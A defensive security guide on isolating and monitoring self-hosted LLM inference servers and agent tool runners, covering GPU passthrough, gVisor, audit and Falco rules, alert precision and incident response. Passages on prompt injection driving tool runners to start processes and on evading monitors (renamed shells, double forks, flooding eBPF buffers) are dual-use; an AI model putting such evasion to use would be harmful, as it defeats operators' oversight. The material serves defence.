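With GPU passthrough, the host assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine (VM), and the driver runs in the VM's own kernel. An attacker who exploits a driver bug then controls that VM, including the model weights and prompts in it, but not the host's kernel. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw, for example in the software that runs the VM.

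The GPU can read and write memory directly, so the host also has to restrict which memory it can reach, using a hardware unit called the IOMMU. Marczykowski-Górecki (2024), in *GPU Security*, found that CUDA programs ran with passthrough on all the Nvidia GPUs tested, which came from four generations. A hostile VM might still be able to freeze the whole machine, or damage the GPU by turning off its protection against overheating.

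Senges chose containers partly because he expected VMs to be slower, but he didn't measure this. With GPU passthrough, the slowdown may well be small for a model that fits into GPU memory, because the VM sends its commands directly to the GPU. Passthrough normally dedicates a GPU to one VM, which would also have suited his plan to give each project its own GPU. The extra administration is a more convincing objection to VMs, since each one has its own kernel and driver to update.

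| Setup | Bug in general kernel code | Bug in a GPU command the model needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Can expose the host | Can expose the host | Little |
| gVisor with nvproxy | Usually out of reach | Can expose the host | Limited choice of GPUs, drivers and functions |
| VM with GPU passthrough | Exposes the VM | Exposes the VM | A dedicated GPU and another system to maintain |

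An ordinary container with a strict policy is often reasonable for a company's internal server with trusted users. gVisor makes more sense for code that may attack the kernel in many ways, such as programs written by an agent. A service that runs GPU code for competing customers should use VMs or separate machines, because the driver is the most exposed part and gVisor passes commands through to it.

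With gVisor or a VM, the operator also has to enforce the ban on spawning inside the sandbox. If an attacker's code in the worker starts a shell, gVisor's sentry or the VM's kernel handles the execve call, so the host's SELinux or AppArmor policy never checks it. A VM can run its own SELinux or AppArmor policy. In gVisor, the worker can instead install a seccomp filter on itself, which the sentry enforces.

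## Detecting unauthorised process starts

If SELinux blocks an attacker's attempt to start a shell from the inference worker, the attacker's code is still running in the worker. If the policy is too permissive, the shell starts and SELinux logs nothing. The operator needs to know about both cases. Spawn monitoring records successful and failed program starts and compares them with what each process is supposed to do.

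### Recording, killing and refusing

A monitoring tool can handle an unwanted start in three ways:

- It can record the start after the fact. The program runs, and a person or another tool reads the record later.
- It can kill the program after it has started.
- It can refuse the start, so that execve returns an error and the program never runs.

An unauthorised program may act before the monitor's kill signal arrives. In the start-up test by Wang and Zheng, the small program echo took only about a millisecond without a sandbox. If a monitor takes 20 milliseconds to receive an event, match it against its rules and send the signal, the program could read a file of API keys and send it over an open connection well before then. It could also start a second program, which keeps running unless the monitor kills the whole process tree.

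Detection from recorded events can be even slower. Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables*, a detection rule for Elastic's log-analysis software, searches the last nine minutes of stored events. An alert may therefore arrive minutes after the program started, which is soon enough to cut short an intrusion that lasts for hours but too late to prevent the theft of a key.

### Where the records come from

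The Linux audit system is part of the kernel and writes a record when a system call matches a rule. These two rules would cover the inference worker from the SELinux example:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F subj_type=llm_worker_t -k llm-worker-exec
-a always,exit -F arch=b32 -S execve,execveat -F subj_type=llm_worker_t -k llm-worker-exec
```

The two rules select calls by processes in the worker's domain and tag each record with the search term llm-worker-exec. The operator needs both rules because 32-bit system calls have different numbers from 64-bit ones. On a system without SELinux, the rules can select by user ID instead.

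A refused start and a successful one leave different audit records:

| Part of the record | Refused by SELinux | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| success | no | yes |
| exit | -13, "permission denied" | 0 |
| comm and exe | Still the worker's name and program | The new program's name and path |
| Arguments | Missing | In a separate record of type EXECVE |

The kernel records the arguments only once the new program has loaded.

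Attempts that a seccomp filter refuses normally appear only in the filter's own log records, if its logging is on.

SELinux and AppArmor denial records cover only actions the policy refuses, and dontaudit rules can hide some of those. The records are still the easiest source to set up, since the kernel writes them without any extra software.

Most newer monitors use eBPF, a way to load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel first verifies that each program can't crash or hang the machine. An eBPF program can attach to a tracepoint, a fixed place in the kernel's code that exists for observation. The kernel reaches one tracepoint only after execve has succeeded, so a monitor that uses only that one has no record of refused starts. Another tracepoint, at the end of every system call, also covers failed calls and their error codes.

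An eBPF program attached to a tracepoint can't make execve fail, but it can send a kill signal from inside the kernel before the new program has run. This nearly eliminates the delay that slower monitors leave between a process starting and being killed. To refuse the start, the eBPF program has to attach to the kind of security hook that SELinux and AppArmor use.

| Source | Successful start | Start refused by SELinux or AppArmor | Can it refuse a start? |
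|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rule for execve | Recorded with arguments | Recorded without arguments | No |
| Denial record | Normally nothing | Recorded, unless a rule suppresses it | No, it reports a refusal |
| eBPF at the tracepoint for successful starts | Recorded | Nothing | No |
| eBPF at the end of the system call | Recorded | Recorded with an error code | No |
| eBPF on a security hook | Recorded, if the program reports it | Usually nothing, because the refusal comes earlier | Yes |

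An operator who wants both kinds of event could combine an audit rule with the denial records. Adding eBPF makes sense when the operator also needs process trees, container names or the ability to block process starts.

### Building a rule for the inference worker

The worker in the example service has no reason to start any program after start-up. A rule for detecting process starts can therefore be short, but every condition in the rule can go wrong.

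The usual starting point is a condition that matches all program starts. The standard rules of Falco (2023), an open-source monitor that reads system calls, define a spawned process like this:

```
evt.type in (execve, execveat) and evt.dir=<
```

The second half selects the end of the call. Older versions of Falco produced one event when a call began and another when it ended. Falco 0.42 dropped the first event, so newer rules can leave out the second half. Sysdig, which created Falco, says the change makes it up to 30% faster.

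On its own, this condition matches every program start on the machine. Falco's rule for unexpected shells also requires that the new program have one of eight names, such as bash or dash, and that one of its ancestor processes be on a list of servers that should not start shells. The list contains web servers, databases and mail servers, but no LLM servers. If an attacker starts a shell from llama-server, the rule raises no alert unless the operator has added llama-server to the list.

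Falco checks all of a process's ancestors, which is better than checking only the parent. If the attacker's shell runs curl, the shell is curl's parent and the worker is its grandparent. Elastic's rule checks the direct parent, so it misses a compiler that llama-server starts through a script.

Choosing which programs to alert on is easier for the inference worker than for most processes, because the operator can treat every start as suspicious. Elastic's rule instead looks for compilers and packaging tools, because attackers can use a local model to write malware and then compile it on the spot. Its list of parent processes includes Ollama, llama-server and many coding assistants, but not vLLM. A Python process counts as a parent only if its command line contains the name of one of eight frameworks for building AI applications, so an ordinary vLLM server doesn't match.

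Arguments help distinguish a program's harmful uses from its harmless ones. Elastic's rule raises an alert for the C compiler gcc only if the command line names a source file and an output file, so checking gcc's version doesn't trigger it. But matching text is fragile. The rule also skips any C compilation whose command line contains "git", even if the match comes from a source file named digits.c. People also put passwords in arguments, so a log that records arguments needs as much protection as the passwords.

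The rule must also allow for start-up, when vLLM legitimately executes Python to create its worker processes and other software may run a compiler. Falco's standard rules count a process as new for five seconds, which is far too short for a server that takes minutes to load its weights. Falco's suggested alternative is to check the age of the parent process, which works if the worker starts the shell directly. But if the attacker's code forks twice, the shell's direct parent is only moments old and looks like part of a start-up. The age of the container is a better measure, and according to Elastic's *Falco Integration*, Falco reports it in nanoseconds.

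The user ID is better for ranking alerts than for filtering them. A program that the worker starts normally runs under the worker's account. If it runs as root, the intruder has gained privileges, and a rule limited to the worker's account would miss it. The ID can also differ between a container and its host. In Synacktiv's container, llama-server runs as user 1000, but on the host it is user 101000, so the operator has to test which number a tool reports.

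Put together for a worker in a container of its own, the rule could look like this:

```
- rule: Program started by the inference worker
  desc: A descendant of the worker called execve after start-up
  condition: >
    evt.type in (execve, execveat)
    and container.name = llm-worker
    and proc.aname = llm-worker
    and container.duration > 600000000000
  output: >
    Worker tried to start a program (requested=%evt.arg.filename
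    program=%proc.exepath command=%proc.cmdline user=%user.name)
  priority: CRITICAL
```

The field proc.aname matches the name of any ancestor, and 600,000,000,000 nanoseconds is ten minutes. The condition doesn't depend on the new program's name, so renaming a shell doesn't help the attacker. It should also match refused calls. Falco's own shell rule is likely to miss these, because a process whose call is refused keeps the worker's name instead of taking the shell's.

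The output includes both the requested path and the program that ran. These differ when the path is a link, as /bin/sh usually is. Falco 0.42 accidentally omitted the requested path, and version 0.43 restored it.

This rule would not detect an attack during the first ten minutes. The operator can cover that period with a separate rule that permits only the programs the server is known to need, such as its own Python interpreter.

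### vigil and its profiles

vigil, an open-source tool from the Vector Institute in Canada, combines monitoring with refusal. Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* describes how it follows a server's process tree:

1. A profile names the server's main process, for instance ollama.
2. When a process with that name starts, an eBPF program adds its process ID to a list.
3. When a listed process forks, the child joins the list automatically.
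4. vigil reports events only from listed processes.
5. When a process exits, vigil removes its ID, because Linux may later give the same number to an unrelated process.

Recording the parent-child relationship at the fork is more reliable than looking it up later. If a parent exits, Linux assigns its children to another process, and a later lookup would no longer lead back to the server. Following the process tree also excludes unrelated programs with common names, such as an editor's copy of Node.js.

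Other eBPF programs attach to the security hooks for opening files, making connections and executing programs. If an executable's path is on a blocklist, the hook returns an error and the executable doesn't start.

It is less clear what happens to a program that is on no list. A profile can name the permitted commands, but the execution hook checks blocked paths. The Vector Institute's *vigil* sets out a design in which a background process compares events with the profile and writes its decisions to the list that the hooks read. If it updates the list only after an unexpected program has appeared, the program's first start succeeds and vigil refuses the next. An operator should test this by running a harmless program that the profile doesn't mention.

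Following the installation instructions literally on an Ubuntu server would turn off AppArmor at the next restart. The step that does this adds `lsm=bpf` to the kernel's boot parameters, which replaces the whole list of active security modules. The operator should instead set `lsm=` to the existing list, shown in `/sys/kernel/security/lsm`, with `bpf` added.

Separate profiles for each server make sense because Ollama has to start its own runner processes, while llama-server normally starts none. The Ollama profile is available and denies by default. The Vector Institute's main page lists the vLLM and llama.cpp profiles as "Coming soon", although its design page shows them as part of the program. Until this discrepancy is resolved, operators of vLLM and llama.cpp should expect to write their own profiles.

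Falco's rules, Elastic's rule and vigil all come without measured detection or false-alarm rates. Falco's developers warn that its shell rule can be noisy and tell operators to set aside time for tuning. The rule already has dozens of exceptions for package managers, backup scripts and similar software. Elastic expects false alarms from developers who compile code that a model wrote. An operator can't work out from these warnings how many attacks a rule would miss.

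### A health check every 30 seconds

Synacktiv's server shows how much depends on the parent condition. Senges configured a health check that runs the program test inside the container to find out whether llama-server's socket exists. He set no interval, so the default of 30 seconds applies, which Podman gives in its manual. The check continues for as long as the container runs:

86,400 seconds per day / 30 seconds = 2,880 checks per day

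llama-server doesn't start these checks. Red Hat's *Monitoring container vitality and availability with Podman* (2019) explains that Podman schedules them with systemd timers and runs the command inside the container. The program test therefore has the container's user and files, but it isn't a descendant of llama-server.

| Rule | Alerts per day from health checks |
|---|---|
| Any program start in the container | At least 2,880 |
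| Any program start by a descendant of llama-server | 0 |

The real number for the broader rule is higher because Senges wrote the command as plain text, which Podman passes to `/bin/sh`. Each check therefore starts a shell, which then starts `test`, making 5,760 `execve` calls a day. A rule that flags any shell in the container would also raise 2,880 false alarms a day. Falco's standard rule for shells in containers avoids these by requiring a terminal, which a scheduled check doesn't have.

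An operator can prevent the extra shell by writing the command as a JSON array, which Podman runs directly. This also helps under an AppArmor profile without execution rules, where the shell would probably be unable to start `test`, and Podman would report a working server as unhealthy.

Excluding every program named `test` would stop the broader rule's false alarms, but an attacker could give a malicious program the same name. The rule for descendants needs no exclusion, but it misses programs that an intruder starts in the container from outside, for example with stolen access to Podman. Falco exposes the configured health check as a field, so a second rule can catch these programs by alerting on any outside start that differs from it.

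### How many alerts are real

The precision of a rule is the share of its alerts that point to a real attack:

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

The attack figures in the following calculation are invented. Suppose an operator runs Synacktiv's container for 30 days, with the health check written as an array. In that time, an attacker breaks into llama-server once and starts a shell, which starts curl and Python. A library in llama-server also tries twice to run a harmless helper program.

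| Rule | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any start in the container | 3 | 86,402 | 0.003% |
| Start by llama-server itself | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Start by any descendant of llama-server | 3 | 2 | 60% |

All three rules detect the attack, but nobody would find it among 86,405 alerts. The rule for direct children produces the fewest alerts, while the rule for all descendants shows the investigator more of what the attacker did.

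Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If the break-in happens once in five years instead of once a month, the descendant rule produces 120 false alerts for the same three true ones, and its precision falls to 2.4%. The rule is no worse than before, because it still produces only two false alerts a month, which somebody can check in a few minutes. For events as rare as break-ins, the number of false alerts per week is therefore a better guide than precision.

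The easiest way to reduce the number of alerts is often to remove their cause. For example, loading CUDA's kernel module at boot stops alerts about modprobe without adding an exception that an attacker could use.

### Tool runners that are supposed to start programs

None of this works for a tool runner that executes shell commands. It routinely starts shells, interpreters and compilers, and an attack through prompt injection starts much the same processes. The monitor has to link each process to the tool call it belongs to.

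Wang and Zheng point out that the software around an agent often has this information. It knows which tool the model called, what the previous step did and whether the task should start a process at all. In the example service, the broker can pass the information on:

1. The broker approves a tool call, gives it a number, and logs the number with the tool's name, the arguments and the conversation.
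2. It puts the runner in a new cgroup, a kernel group for managing processes together, and logs the group's name with the call.
3. Every process the runner starts joins the same group, even if its parent has exited.
4. The monitor attaches the group's name to each program start.
5. When the call ends, the broker kills everything left in the group.

A cgroup is a better link than a process ID, which Linux reuses, or an environment variable, which the runner can change. The runner must not have permission to move processes between cgroups.

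The operator can then compare each process tree with the approved call:

| Tool call | Expected programs | Reason for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the weather | The runner only | Any other program |
| Write a spreadsheet | The runner, perhaps with a file converter | Any other program |
| Run a project's tests | A shell, Python, a compiler and whatever the tests need | A program that outlives the call, or one unrelated to testing |

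The comparison gives strong evidence for the first two tools, because they do so little, but weak evidence for the tests. A project's test script may have good reasons to download files or start a server, so a list of expected programs would have to permit nearly every program an attacker would want to run.

Even a perfect link between the broker's log and the process tree shows only which call started a program. If an injected instruction caused the call, the broker will still have logged it as approved, and the process tree will match the log. The investigator then has to read the conversation to see where the instruction came from, but without the link, finding the right conversation among thousands could take days.

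Some setups break the link between a process and the tool call that started it. A tool server that stays running between calls handles several calls in one process, so a child process could belong to any of them. Starting a new server for each call avoids this. If Docker runs the tool, the process is outside the broker's group, so the broker has to log the container's ID instead.

Sandlock's supervisor can use information from the broker before a program starts. If a tool should never start programs, the supervisor can deny every execve call, regardless of its arguments. For a shell tool, it can tighten the sandbox instead.

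### What spawn monitoring misses

Code that runs inside an existing process, as in vLLM's parser flaw CVE-2025-9141, may not trigger a spawn alert. Monitoring files and connections can detect some of this activity. For example, vigil also observes opened files, outgoing connections and memory mappings. If a worker should have no network access, a connection attempt is as suspicious as starting a shell.

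Process-start records show little of what a permitted interpreter does. They contain "python3" and perhaps the name of a script, but not the script's contents. If the code arrives through standard input, the arguments don't identify it at all.

Renaming a program evades rules that look for it by name. For example, a copy of bash with an ordinary-sounding name doesn't match any of the eight shell names in Falco's list. Rules that check which process started the program are harder to evade, but they usually identify the parent by name too, and a process can change its own name. Its SELinux domain or cgroup is harder to fake.

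Monitors can also lose events. eBPF programs pass events to the monitor through a buffer of limited size, which may fill up when the machine is busy. Falco's rules contain special cases for processes whose name or parent is missing because of lost events. An operator should make the monitor report such losses, since an attacker could start thousands of harmless processes to fill the buffer, so that the event for a harmful one is lost.

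The host's SELinux or AppArmor policy does not control processes started inside gVisor or a virtual machine. The host's monitor does not detect them either, so the operator needs a second monitor inside that environment.

An attacker who controls the kernel can stop the monitor, remove its eBPF programs or feed it false events. An attacker with root access can often do the same. Sending each record to another machine as soon as it arrives protects the records made before the takeover. The other machine should also raise an alarm if the records stop.

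### After an alert

A refused process start in the worker warrants the same response as a successful one, because unexpected code is running there either way. In a tool runner, a single refusal more often means that the model made a mistake, so the broker can end that call and keep the rest of the service running unless the attempts continue.

Elastic advises terminating the AI process and the programs it started, then examining the executables and the audit log. Terminating a process destroys its memory, which may be the only place where an attacker's in-process code exists. If the service runs in a container, pausing the container first is often better, because this stops the processes at once and lets the operator copy their memory before ending them. The copy will contain users' prompts and should be protected like the live service. If data is leaving the machine, the operator should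 cut the network connection before doing anything else.

Senges set systemd to restart llama-server after a failure, and a kill signal normally counts as one. If a monitor kills the server, systemd would restart it with the same flaw and possibly the same malicious model file. His Podman command also includes the option `--rm`, which deletes the container and any files changed inside it when it stops. Both settings are reasonable for daily operation, but the response plan has to switch off the restart and save the files before the monitor kills the server.

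The following evidence is worth keeping:

- the audit records, denial records and monitor events from before and after the alert
- the process tree, with open files and connections
- the container's image and changed files
- the model files, or a cryptographic hash of each one
- the conversation and the broker's log of tool calls

Falco 0.42 added a function that records system-call events for later analysis. It is off by default, records for five seconds unless a rule sets another duration, and saves its files under /tmp. An operator who wants to use it in an investigation has to turn it on beforehand, and should set a longer duration and a safer storage location.

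Next, the operator replaces every credential the affected process could read. In the example service, a tool runner can read at most one key and the broker can read all the tool keys. A combined server such as llama-server can read any keys in its environment. The worker should hold no keys, but users may have pasted passwords into their prompts, so they need to be told about the intrusion. The operator should issue the new credentials from a different machine and give them only to a rebuilt service, because an intruder still present would read them too.

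Before restarting the service, the operator should rebuild the container from a trusted image, check the model files against hashes from a trusted source, and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. If the cause is still unknown, the operator can restart the service with tools turned off, a stricter policy and closer monitoring.
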